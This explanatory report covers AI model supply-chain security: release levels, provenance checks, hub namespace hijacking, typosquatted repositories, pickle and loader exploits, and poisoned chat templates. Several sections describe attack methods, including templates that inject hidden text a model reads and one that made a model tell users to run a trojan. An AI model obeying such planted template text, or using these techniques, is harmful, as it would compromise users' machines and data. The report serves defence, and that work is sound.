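# How the source of an AI model affects its security: open and closed releases, fine-tuned and domain-specific models, and model cards

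## What a model consists of and how models are released

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers, called weights, that an algorithm adjusts repeatedly as it trains the model on examples. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks by a large group of experts. Few organisations can pay that, so most use a model that somebody else made. They rent access to a closed model, which stays on its developer's servers, download an open one, or use a version that a third party has adapted to a task or field. This choice affects security because it determines which parts of the model the user can examine, who can change them, who sees the user's data, and what anyone can do about a flaw found after release.

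### What a download contains

People usually download models from a model hub, a site where anyone can publish one. The best known is Hugging Face, which hosts over 3 million models according to its *Hub documentation*. Each model is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a history of changes. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (2026), a post on a technical blog, lists the typical contents: the weights, often split into numbered parts with an index; a configuration file; several tokenizer files; a README; and sometimes Python code.

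When someone types a question, the chat template, a short script, lays out the conversation as one string, with markers that show where each speaker begins. The tokenizer cuts the string into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number. The model uses its weights to compute how likely every possible next token is, and the software picks one and adds it to the end. These two steps repeat until the answer is complete.

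The configuration file, which Hugging Face calls the model's blueprint, holds settings such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* points out that the settings and weights do not make a working model until some code interprets them. That code normally comes from a library already on the user's machine, such as Hugging Face's own Transformers. Some repositories include their own code, which Transformers runs only if the user turns on an option. Hugging Face advises turning it on only for repositories that users trust and whose code they have read, because the code runs on their computer. Pickle, an older file format for weights, poses a similar danger because it can run code when loaded, and Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends a safer format called safetensors.

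The small files released with a model's weights can strongly affect how it behaves. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, that derive from the same base model. Mistral's format puts a pair of instruction markers around each user message, while Zephyr's uses a label naming the speaker, and either model would perform far worse with the other's format. In transformers-community's *custom_generate_example*, a demonstration repository of 1.99 GB, the chat template takes up 2.51 kB and the configuration 687 bytes. Someone who edited that template could change every conversation with the model without changing the weights, and a user who checked only the weights file would miss the edit.

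With a closed model, the user receives none of these files. The user's software sends text to a service and gets an answer back. The provider runs the weights, tokenizer and template on its own machines, along with any filters and logging it adds.

### Base models, fine-tuned models and domain-specific models

In *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, a paper that came out of an April 2024 workshop, Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang describe foundation models as large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and that others can adapt to many tasks. When someone builds another model on a foundation model, the foundation model is called the base model. After its initial training, a base language model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. To get a model that answers, developers train it further on a smaller set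 of examples laid out as conversations. This kind of further training is called fine-tuning. Srikumar and colleagues note that it can make a model safer or less safe, depending on who does it and how.

A domain-specific model serves one field, such as medicine or law. The term describes what a model is for, while "fine-tuned" describes how it was made, so a model can be both. One example is Meditron, a medical model that a research team built from Meta's Llama. A model trained from scratch on biological sequences is also domain-specific, but it has no base model.

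A derivative is any model made from another model's weights, and fine-tuning is only one way to make one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four relations that the hub can record between a model and its base: finetune, adapter, merge and quantized. An ordinary fine-tune produces a complete new set of weights of the same size. An adapter leaves the base unchanged and adds a small set of weights. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. For a weight matrix *W* in the base, with *d* rows and *k* columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, *B* (*d* rows by *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows by *k* columns). The model then computes with *W* + *BA* in place of *W*, usually with a scaling factor on *BA*. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, the adapter holds 131,072 numbers for a matrix of about 16.8 million, less than 1%. An adapter does nothing by itself, and with the wrong base it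 produces nonsense or worse, so *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a set of course notes, asks publishers of adapters to name the exact base model and revision.

"Merge" has two meanings. On the hub, it means a combination of two or more models' weights, in the simplest case their average, so a merge has several parents. It can also mean merging an adapter into its base, where engineers permanently add *BA* to *W* and publish the sum as a single model. This model is convenient to deploy, but its files no longer separate the base weights from the changes made by later training.

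A quantized copy of a model stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 35 GB at 4 bits, a reduction that often lets it run on one machine instead of a rack of hardware. Rounding the weights changes the model's behaviour somewhat. Hugging Face asks publishers to put quantized copies in a separate repository and to document the difference in performance. People who quantize a model often also convert it to another file format, such as GGUF, which is used to run models on ordinary computers.

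Several parties can apply these steps to the same model in turn. Suppose that a software supplier takes Meditron, trains an adapter on discharge letters and merges it in. Another party quantizes the result so that it fits on one server, and a hospital installs that copy as an assistant for its doctors. Meta made the base model, the Meditron team adapted it for medicine, and two more parties have changed it since, yet the hospital may know only the name on the last repository. Records of a model's history are patchy even for well-known models. Meditron-70B's page on Hugging Face lacked the field that names its base model until a Hugging Face employee, davanstrien, proposed adding it in *Add base_model metadata* and the repository's maintainers agreed.

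### Degrees of release

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access between fully closed and fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven. Five levels are enough to distinguish models by what users can do with them.

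In the most closed releases, a developer offers its model only as a service. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model by uploading examples. The developer trains the model on its own servers and keeps the new weights there. Srikumar and colleagues point out that customers can sometimes use fine-tuning to get around safety measures. However, the developer can still monitor customers' use directly and cut off their access.

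With gated weights, the publisher puts the files on a hub but makes people request access. By default, Hugging Face grants access to any user who agrees to share contact details, but a publisher can choose to review requests manually and refuse some. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart reports being refused access to Meta's repositories for SAM 3 and 3.1, models that pick out objects in images, despite giving a university affiliation and a research purpose. Gating lets the publisher decide who gets a copy, but gives it no control over that copy afterwards beyond the obligations in the licence.

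Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers release neither the training code nor the data. Many also have licences that restrict their use. Srikumar and colleagues mention restrictions based on number of users, age or location, and Meta's Llama models have restrictive terms of their own. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, appear to have fewer restrictions. minpeter's third-party repository, *gpt-oss*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use. However, uploaders fill in licence tags themselves, so an organisation that means to rely on this licence should read the terms in OpenAI's own repository.

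Full open source asks for a good deal more. The Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI in 2024. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, to study it, to modify it and to share it, with or without changes. For those freedoms to mean something the developer has to supply three things:

- the parameters, including the weights;
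- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
- information about the training data, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition does not prescribe how a developer should license the parameters. InfoQ (2024) put this down to unsettled questions about copyright.

The third item, the most disputed, requires information about the training data but not always the data itself. Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by what the law allows. Developers must share any data that anyone may freely reshare. For data that is public or on sale, they must say where to get it. For data they cannot pass on, such as patient records, a detailed description is enough, and the document gives the example of a hospital using the description to assemble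 a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. Critics argue that releasing anything less than all the data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security. The Initiative replies that requiring all of it would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields like medicine. That reply is reasonable as licensing policy, but the critics are right about security, because nobody can search a description for a harmful example that someone slipped into the data.

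Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they lacked components or had incompatible terms. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. The Open Source Initiative says that these results are not certifications and that it will not review individual systems, so no official body verifies the "open source" label on a model's page.

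The table shows who holds which powers at each degree. The examples in the two service rows come from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026), and developers often change such offers.

| Degree of release | Who can inspect the model | Who can alter it | Who can monitor its use | Who can withdraw it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service only | The developer; users see only answers | The developer | The provider of the service | The developer, for everyone at once | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
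| Service with fine-tuning | The developer; users see only answers | The developer; customers, within the limits of the service | The provider of the service | The developer, for everyone at once | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Gated weights | Anyone the publisher admits | Anyone admitted, within the licence | Whoever runs the copy | The publisher can stop new downloads but cannot recall copies | SAM 3 (Meta) |
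| Open weights | Anyone, but without the full training data and code | Anyone, within the licence | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies exist | gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) |
| Full open source | Anyone, including the training code and a description of the data | Anyone, and they can attempt to rebuild it | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody, once copies exist | OLMo (Ai2) |

The withdrawal column shows the sharpest change, which is between service and download. A hub can delete a repository, which stops many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but anyone who kept a copy can still use it or post it elsewhere. The host of a closed model can also fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and rely on people to install it.

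Who can monitor a model's use depends on who owns the computer it runs on. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can watch their requests much as the provider of a closed model can. Like users of a closed model, they see only the answers, and they have to trust the host about which model produced them. They can still download the weights and run them elsewhere. Whether open or closed models are more secure on balance is a separate question, and the answer depends on who is trying to protect what.

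### Two senses in which a model is an asset

In security, an asset is anything worth protecting. A model is an asset to its owner, who paid for it and wants to keep it secret, intact and running. It is also an asset to its users, who may not own it but depend on it and need reasons to trust it.

Security specialists divide protection into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that nobody has changed it without permission, and availability means that it works when the people entitled to it need it. A model's owners and users both want all three, but for different things.

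The main confidentiality risk for the owner of a closed model is theft of the weights. A thief could remove the safeguards (the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests) and would then have one of the most capable models without the legal and commercial pressures that restrain its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might choose not to disclose it. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. The developer of an open-weight model has chosen to give up this confidentiality, but still has good reason to care whether copies under its name are genuine.

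For a user, confidentiality concerns what goes into the model. The hospital in the example runs a downloaded model on its own server, so its patients' notes stay in the building, whereas a closed service would receive them. In exchange, the hospital takes on more of the work of keeping the model available. The supplier cannot retire a model that sits on the hospital's machine, but the hospital has to repair the server when it fails, even at night, and has to notice and install fixes itself.

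One organisation can be both an owner and a user. If the hospital trained an adapter on its own discharge letters, it would own that adapter but still be only a user of everything the adapter is built on. It would want to keep the adapter secret, because models can reproduce passages from their training text.

Integrity is the property that users most easily misread. If a downloaded file matches the publisher's copy bit for bit, the user can conclude that nobody tampered with it after its release, but not that the publisher's file was sound. The hospital's model could pass every such check, and the hospital would still know nothing about the examples its supplier used in training.

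## Provenance: establishing which model one has and where it came from

A model's provenance is the record of who made it, from what and by which steps, and whether it has changed since. It covers four separate questions, and good evidence on one may not help answer another. The hospital with the adapted copy of Meditron would want to know who published the model it installed, whether the files are the ones the publisher released, which models it descends from, and what data and training steps produced it.

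| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who published the model? | A signature tied to an identity that the user has confirmed elsewhere | Whether the publisher is honest and careful |
| Are the files unaltered? | Matching hashes, or a download pinned to an exact version | Whether the files were sound when they came out |
| Which models does it descend from? | The publisher's statement, tested against the weights or the outputs | Relatives that nobody thought to compare it with |
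| What data and steps made it? | Training records, code and data | Whether the records are complete, and whether the data hides harmful examples |

Many users look for all four answers in the repository's name and on its page, both of which are written by whoever runs the account.

### Why a name is not an identity

On Hugging Face, a model's name consists of an account and a title, as in openai/privacy-filter. Only one account can hold a given name at a time. A user can tell from the name which account has the files today, but not who runs that account or who ran it last year.

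Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' threat research team Unit 42, reported in *Model Namespace Reuse* that anyone can register the name of an account after its owner deletes it. The new holder can then upload a model under the old model's name, and any program that still requests the model by that name will download the new holder's files.

Whether users get any warning depends on how the original owner left. If the owner simply deleted the account, requests for the model fail until somebody re-registers the name, which alerts users to the problem. If the owner first transferred the model to another account, as a company might after a takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their code. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the same requests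 fetch the attacker's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tried this on two large cloud platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered Hugging Face models whose original accounts no longer existed. On each platform, the researchers took over an abandoned name, uploaded a model with code that opened a connection back to their own servers, and deployed it. This gave them access to the environment running the model, which on Vertex AI was a container with limited scope. On Azure, they obtained the endpoint's permissions, which gave them a first foothold in the customer's environment. Google's catalogue had marked such models with a green tick, which meant only that Google had verified that they could be deployed. They also found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that referred to reusable names. Google now scans daily for models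 whose accounts have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI, but these scans don't protect a hospital that uses its own script to fetch a model by name.

An attacker who does not want to wait for an abandoned name can register a similar one. In 2025, a comparison of 1,020,755 models on Hugging Face with the 100 most downloaded ones found 1,574 potentially malicious look-alikes, about 164 of which (10.4%) had suspicious or harmful characteristics. Among 127,011 organisation names, 302 imitated another organisation's, and about 15 of those (4.8%) showed explicit malicious intent. Most look-alikes are therefore probably harmless, which makes sense because people on the site routinely name a derivative after its parent. A filter for similar names would thus mostly flag innocent people. The count of models leaves out imitations of models outside the top 100.

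In May 2026 an account called Open-OSS published a fake copy of Privacy Filter, an OpenAI model that removes personal details from text. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the description was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, and the repository included a script that installed software to steal passwords and other data. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. HiddenLayer, the security company that found it, believed that these figures "were almost certainly artificially inflated", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. If attackers can buy or fake popularity, download counts don't help users tell whether a repository is genuine.

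The fake Qwen2 models that the company Pluto Security reported in October 2026 were cruder. Qwen2 is a family of open-weight models that Alibaba publishes under the account name Qwen. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Pluto's findings, describes 31 malicious repositories across seven accounts, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. It contained no real model, but had a script that installed a hidden cryptocurrency miner. Hugging Face's automatic scanners did not flag it, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was ordinary Python code that users had to allow to run.

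Pluto's researchers warned that download counts do not show how many servers were infected, and they estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000. The campaign's persistence is more worrying than the money it made. Hugging Face removed the first accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an account that had posted a fake fine-tune of Llama returned under a new name five hours later with a "model" that had no weights. Creating a new account is easy, so removing one does little to stop the person behind it.

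The simplest defence against look-alikes is to follow the link to the hub from the developer's own website instead of searching the hub. This confirms who the publisher is at the time of the visit. To be sure of getting the same files later, the user needs a way to identify them that does not depend on names.

### Hashes, pinned versions and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The usual one, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. If one bit of a 140 GB weights file changes, the whole string changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. To check a download, the user obtains the expected hash, computes the hash of the copy on disk and compares the two.

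A hash check can expose a fake repository only if the expected hash comes from a source the attacker does not control, such as the developer's website or a record of the version the user tested earlier. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, which is enough to catch a damaged download. It does not help against a fake repository, because the page displays the correct hashes of the fake files. The check should cover every file, including the chat template, and not just the weights.

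Pinning applies the same idea to a whole repository. Hugging Face keeps each model's files in Git, a system for tracking changes. Every saved version, called a commit, has a 40-character identifier that Git computes from its contents. A program that requests a model by name alone gets the latest version, but if it also gives a commit identifier, it gets exactly that version or an error. Labels such as "main" or "v1.0" do not give this protection, because the owner can move them to a different commit.

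Pinning a model to a specific commit protects against an attacker who re-registers its name. The attacker's new repository has no commit with the pinned identifier, so the download fails instead of delivering the attacker's model. If a model uses custom code, its configuration file can point to code in a different repository, which needs its own pin.

Pinning a model to one version also protects against a publisher who changes it later. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories that found five malicious models. Two of them, from the account Mir2k, had a Windows trojan attached to the end of the model file. Nothing in the file used the trojan until 26 November 2026, when an update altered the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and run it (ThreatRoundup,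 *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT*, 2026). A user pinned to an earlier version would have had the trojan on disk but not received the command.

Pinning also keeps out legitimate fixes until somebody reviews the new version and moves the pin. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend also scanning the repository and then copying it to storage that the organisation controls.

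Hashes and pins show that files match a reference. A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for them. The publisher holds a private key, which creates signatures, and anyone can check them with the matching public key. OpenSSF Model Signing, a tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, does this for a whole model:

1. The publisher's copy of the tool hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest.
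2. It signs the manifest and saves the signature next to the model.
3. The user's copy hashes the downloaded files, compares them with the manifest and checks that the signature comes from the identity the user expects.

Publishers can lose or leak private keys, and users have to find out which public key is the right one. Sigstore, a free signing service that the tool can use, removes the need to keep a private key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links a new key to that account. The publisher signs the manifest and deletes the private key, and Sigstore records the event in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. A company can watch the log for signatures in its name that it did not make.

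A valid signature therefore proves that somebody who controlled a particular account at a particular time signed exactly these files, but the files can still be harmful. The owner of Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter with a valid signature from their own email address, and a user who checked only that the model was signed, not who signed it, would have been reassured. A thief who takes over a real developer's account can sign as that developer. And a developer who has unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the resulting model in good faith.

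It also matters which files the signature covers. Help Net Security's *Yoba malware hides in fake desktop versions of ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) describes archives that contained genuine programs, signed by OpenAI or Anthropic, and a malicious library. The genuine program loaded the library when it started, which infected the victim's computer even though the signature was valid. The equivalent for a model would be a signed weights file beside a doctored template. Signing a manifest of the whole folder prevents this if the user's software rejects any file not listed in the manifest.

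The original developer's hashes and signatures also stop applying once someone fine-tunes or quantizes the model, because this changes its files. Whoever made the change can sign the new files, but the user has to trust them about what the files were made from.

### Testing lineage from the weights

Lineage, the part of provenance that concerns a model's ancestors, is often lost unintentionally, as with the hospital's model. *Mitigating AI Supply Chain Risk Through Model Origin Visibility*, by Stemler and Fordyce, attributes this to routine steps such as fine-tuning a model, merging it with others and releasing the result under a new name. Some publishers hide lineage deliberately. Cisco, the networking company that employs Stemler and Fordyce, points out that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is really a modified copy, and that the hubs often do not verify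 such claims.

Commercial products may also be built on another company's model. Cisco mentions Composer 2, a coding model that the American company Cursor built partly on Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is legitimate if the licence allows it, but a customer who knows only the product's name does not know whose flaws and licence terms may have come with it. The underlying model's origin may also determine whether some customers can buy the product. Stemler and Fordyce cite a draft contract clause from March 2026 in which the US government's purchasing agency proposed to ban AI components from outside the country. Under such a rule, a buyer would need to know where the underlying model came from as well as where the seller is based.

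In May 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that estimates whether two models share an origin. It begins by comparing their configurations, which takes milliseconds, and treats identical architectures as strong evidence that the models are related. This shortcut deserves some suspicion. By Cisco's own account, a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights or trained new ones, and anyone can copy or edit the file. Where the configurations leave doubt, the tool goes on to the weights and computes five signals:

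- the angles between the embeddings of different tokens, an embedding being the list of numbers by which a model represents a token;
- the lengths of those embeddings, which reflect how common words were in training;
- the values in the normalisation layers, small layers that rescale numbers on their way through the model and change little in fine-tuning;
- the way the overall size of the weights rises and falls from the first layer to the last;
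- the weights themselves, compared number by number in a sample of matching layers.

The last signal is the cosine similarity between the two models' weights. It is computed by listing a layer's weights as a vector *u*, listing the same layer's weights in the other model as *v*, and calculating *u·v* / (|*u*||*v*|). Identical weights give 1. Models that different developers trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights agree in sign about as often as they disagree, and the result is close to 0. For a matrix with 16.8 million entries, chance alone would typically move it only about 0.0002 away from zero. If fine-tuning shifts the weight vector by 1% of its length, in a direction unrelated to the original, the cosine with the parent is about 0.99995. A fine-tuned model would therefore need a great deal of retraining before its similarity to its parent fell to the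 level of unrelated models.

The tool combines the signals into a score between 0 and 1 and classifies two models as related if they score above 0.70. It leaves tokenizers out of the score because unrelated developers often use the same one. For example, StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer but no weights.

Cisco tested the tool on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, and it got 4 of the 111 wrong. All four involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers of half the width, or rebuilding the whole vocabulary for a specialised field. They appear to be related pairs that the tool missed, which would mean it found 51 of 55 and raised no false alarms. This is a good result, but the test was small, and zero false alarms in 56 pairs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 5%. The tool can also compare a model with a database of about 150 base models, where even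 a low rate could produce a wrong match.

From Cisco's description, the test pairs do not seem to include deliberately disguised models. A person can reorder the neurons inside a layer, which leaves every answer the same but defeats a number-by-number comparison of the weights. The angles between embeddings would survive this change, so it helps to have several signals. The published figures apply to ordinary derivatives, and a skilled thief might evade detection more often than those figures indicate.

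### Testing lineage from outputs

Nobody outside Cursor can run these comparisons on Composer 2, because the company keeps the weights private. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that needs only outputs. The tester sends many random prompts to the suspected child, the suspected parent and a set of control models that are not its parents, then counts how often the child's output matches each of the others. Unrelated models agree fairly often, since most will continue "the capital of France is" in the same way, so the controls show how much agreement to expect by coincidence.

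Suppose the child matches the suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts and the best control on 45%. The uncertainty in that 17-point gap is roughly 2 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The tester chooses an acceptable rate of false accusations in advance, say 1%, and tightens the threshold to account for the number of controls. The rate stays within that limit only if the controls are well chosen, because a suspected parent trained on much the same data as the child could match the child better than any control does without being related to it. The test also does not limit how often real relatives are missed, because the more training a child receives, the less it resembles its parent.

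*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test that gives the original developer a firmer guarantee. Language models memorise some of their training text, and retain examples from late in training better than those from early on. Developers usually shuffle the examples at random, so a developer who kept the order can check whether a suspect model shows stronger memorisation of the later examples than of the earlier ones.

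If the suspect model has no connection with that training run, any correlation between order and familiarity is due to chance. With 10,000 examples, chance typically produces a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction, and would produce one of 0.05 less than once in a million tests. The false-alarm rate follows from the developer's shuffling, so it does not depend on finding suitable controls. However, the hospital cannot run the test itself unless the developer has published the training data and its order.

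### Data and training steps

A user who knows which model another was derived from still does not know what the derived model learned in later training. This is where the user depends most on records. Even with a fully open release, repeating the training to check them would cost about as much as the original run and would rarely give identical weights, because parallel processors add numbers in varying order, which changes the rounding.

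A signed training record is a less demanding, partial measure. The system that trains the model signs a statement listing the hashes of the base model, the dataset, the code and the finished weights. If the hospital's supplier provided such a record for its adapter, the supplier could not quietly substitute a different dataset after an incident. The record would be more convincing if an independent company ran the training system, since a supplier that controls the system can make it sign a false record. Even an accurate record only identifies the dataset, so somebody still has to examine the discharge letters in it.

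### Four hard cases

A renamed copy is the easiest of these to trace. A file's hash does not depend on its name, so a hash search finds the original if the files are identical. If the copier saved the weights in another format, the hashes differ but the weights still match almost perfectly. Cisco reports that, in its test, its tool recognised every derivative that another organisation had released under a new name. These methods do not show who made the copy or why they renamed it.

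The provenance of a third party's quantized conversion is harder to establish, and more people face this problem because small unofficial accounts produce many of the versions that run on ordinary computers. Attackers take advantage of this. According to The Hacker News, five of the six other malicious repositories linked to the fake Privacy Filter had names that presented them as GGUF conversions. Comparing weights would confirm which model a real conversion came from, since rounding barely changes the direction of the weights, but it could not rule out other changes by the converter. A short round of malicious training might move the weights less than the rounding did, and the chat template is not in the weights. A better check is to download the original at a pinned version, repeat the conversion with the same software and settings, and compare the hashes, though anyone able to do that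 can use their own conversion instead.

A lineage test can correctly link a merged model to its family without identifying its two parents. Most merges average models that share a base, because averaging unrelated weights usually produces nonsense. The merged model's weights therefore look almost identical to those of both parents, the base, and every other fine-tune of that base. To find the parents, an investigator can subtract the base's weights from each model and compare only the changes. If the two parents moved equally far from the base in unrelated directions, the merged model's changes have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with each parent's changes, and close to 0 with those of a fine-tune that was not merged. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a statistical method that returns a set of models instead of a single best match. The user sets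 the confidence with which that set includes every true relative, but the method cannot find a parent that is missing from the list of candidates.

Descent is harder to define when a model is trained on another model's outputs. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a Qwen model on thousands of answers written by Claude. The result contains none of Claude's weights, so a weight comparison would correctly find Qwen and no trace of Claude. An output test might well find a resemblance to Claude, but it could not show whether the developer had copied weights or only answers. The palimpsest test has the same limit in principle, because it checks whether a model is independent of a training run, and a model that learned from the outputs of that run is not. Claude belongs in this model's provenance as a source of training data. If the developer leaves it out of the records, neither Qwen's signature nor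 a perfect match with Qwen's weights will reveal it.

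## Code that runs when a model file is loaded

A downloaded model can harm the computer that loads it before anyone has asked it a question. Weights are numbers and do nothing by themselves, but software may have to follow instructions written by whoever made the file to turn it into a working model. These instructions can be in the weights file, in Python code that comes with it, or in the chat template, where they can do less.

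### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to disk. Because an object can be almost anything, from a table of weights to a half-finished training run, a pickle file holds a list of instructions for rebuilding it, which Python follows one at a time. Some instructions add a number or start a list, and others fetch a function by name and call it. Even harmless files need to call functions, because rebuilding a table of weights requires the function that creates such tables. But a file can name almost any function on the machine, including those that run system commands.

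PyTorch, the library most researchers use to train models, adopted pickle for its files, which often end in .bin or .pt. A harmful instruction in such a file runs with the permissions of the person who loads the file, so on a developer's laptop it could read passwords and source code.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models of this kind on Hugging Face. According to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025), each one checked which operating system it was on and opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face was already checking uploads with Picklescan, a tool that looks for dangerous functions in a pickle's instructions without running them. The models got past Picklescan using a technique that ReversingLabs named nullifAI.

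The files contained an invalid instruction after the harmful ones. In ReversingLabs' tests, Picklescan reported an error when it reached the invalid instruction and failed to report the dangerous functions before it. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it would have run the harmful ones before reaching the invalid one. The files also used a different type of compression from the one PyTorch expects, which ReversingLabs thought was the likely reason Picklescan had not flagged them. That compression also stopped PyTorch's normal loading function from opening the files, so probably few people infected themselves by accident. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of the method, but they seem to have been on the site for more than eight months before Hugging Face removed them and improved Picklescan.

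PyTorch has a more dependable defence, a setting called `weights_only` that limits a pickle to a short list of functions needed to rebuild weights. Version 2.6, released in January 2025, turned it on by default. Programs that use an older version or turn the setting off still run any code in the file.

### What safetensors removes

Hugging Face's safetensors format has no instructions, so a file cannot call a harmful function when it is loaded. The file starts with a header that lists each tensor (a table of weights) with its name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. As Düzgün points out, the loader also rejects any file whose listed tensors do not exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker cannot hide a program after the weights.

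Safetensors protects only the weights file. The same repository can also contain Python code, a chat template and a second copy of the weights in pickle format. The Transformers library normally loads the safetensors copy and falls back on pickle if there isn't one, unless the user sets an option that forbids this. Safetensors also doesn't restrict how a model behaves, so it can store a model that someone has trained to misbehave.

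A model file that holds only data can still be unsafe to load if the program that reads it has a flaw. GGUF stores numbers and text, and loading a GGUF file should not run any code. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a serious error in the GGUF reader of llama.cpp, a popular program for running such models. A calculation could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it. The number then wrapped round to a smaller one, so llama.cpp could read or write outside the memory it had set aside. Attackers can sometimes use errors like this to take control of a program. The developers have fixed this one, but an organisation that relies on a safe format still has to keep its reader up to date.

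### Loading code in the repository

Some models have designs that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers supply Python code to build them. This code can do anything other Python programs can. Hugging Face's libraries are supposed to run it only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, the option described earlier.

In 2026, Zafran Security found ways around this option in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, which has about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) traces all of them to one design error. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so an attacker only had to make it check one thing and load another.

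One flaw affected users who had not asked for any custom code. The loading step turned their empty setting into a file name and ran the file if the repository contained one with that name. The check used a different code path and did not detect the file.

Another flaw arose because the library fetched the configuration file, checked it, and then made a second request about 0.3 seconds later. If the repository's owner changed the configuration between the two requests, the library would run code that it had never checked. This worked only on a first download, before the user had a saved copy. However, the owner of a popular repository could briefly post a malicious configuration, change it back, and catch some users by chance. Pinning the download to one commit should prevent this attack, because both requests would then return the same version.

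A third entry covered three more variants, one of which skipped the check when the library loaded a model from a local folder. This particularly affects careful organisations, since they are the most likely to copy a repository to their own storage first.

Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March. On 1 May, Hugging Face released a corrected version of diffusers, 0.38.0, which performs the check at the step that loads the code. Zafran published its findings on 27 July. Users who have diffusers in an old container image (a packaged copy of an application and its libraries) do not get the correction until they rebuild the image. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers and said Hugging Face had acknowledged it. The format of the weights does not protect against any of these flaws, because the harmful code is in a different file.

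### Chat templates and hidden bytes in GGUF files

Chat templates are written in Jinja, a language that can test conditions and insert text. If the software that runs a template gives it access to Python, a malicious template may be able to reach the operating system. Düzgün notes that programs such as llama.cpp prevent this by using a restricted engine that doesn't run on Python. Even in such an engine, a template can add sentences to the conversation that the model reads but the user never sees.

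The security company Pillar Security described this attack in July 2025, and its *From discovery to large scale validation* reports tests on 18 models and four programs for running them. In a safetensors repository, the template is in a small separate file. In GGUF, it is usually in the same file as the weights, where fewer people look. Pillar Security's *LLM backdoors at the inference level* warns that an attacker can display a clean template on the repository's page and put a different one in the download.

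By November 2026, attackers were using malicious templates on Hugging Face. The five malicious models in Düzgün's scan for the Malspark project came from two accounts and had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. All five were "uncensored" models, with the safeguards removed.

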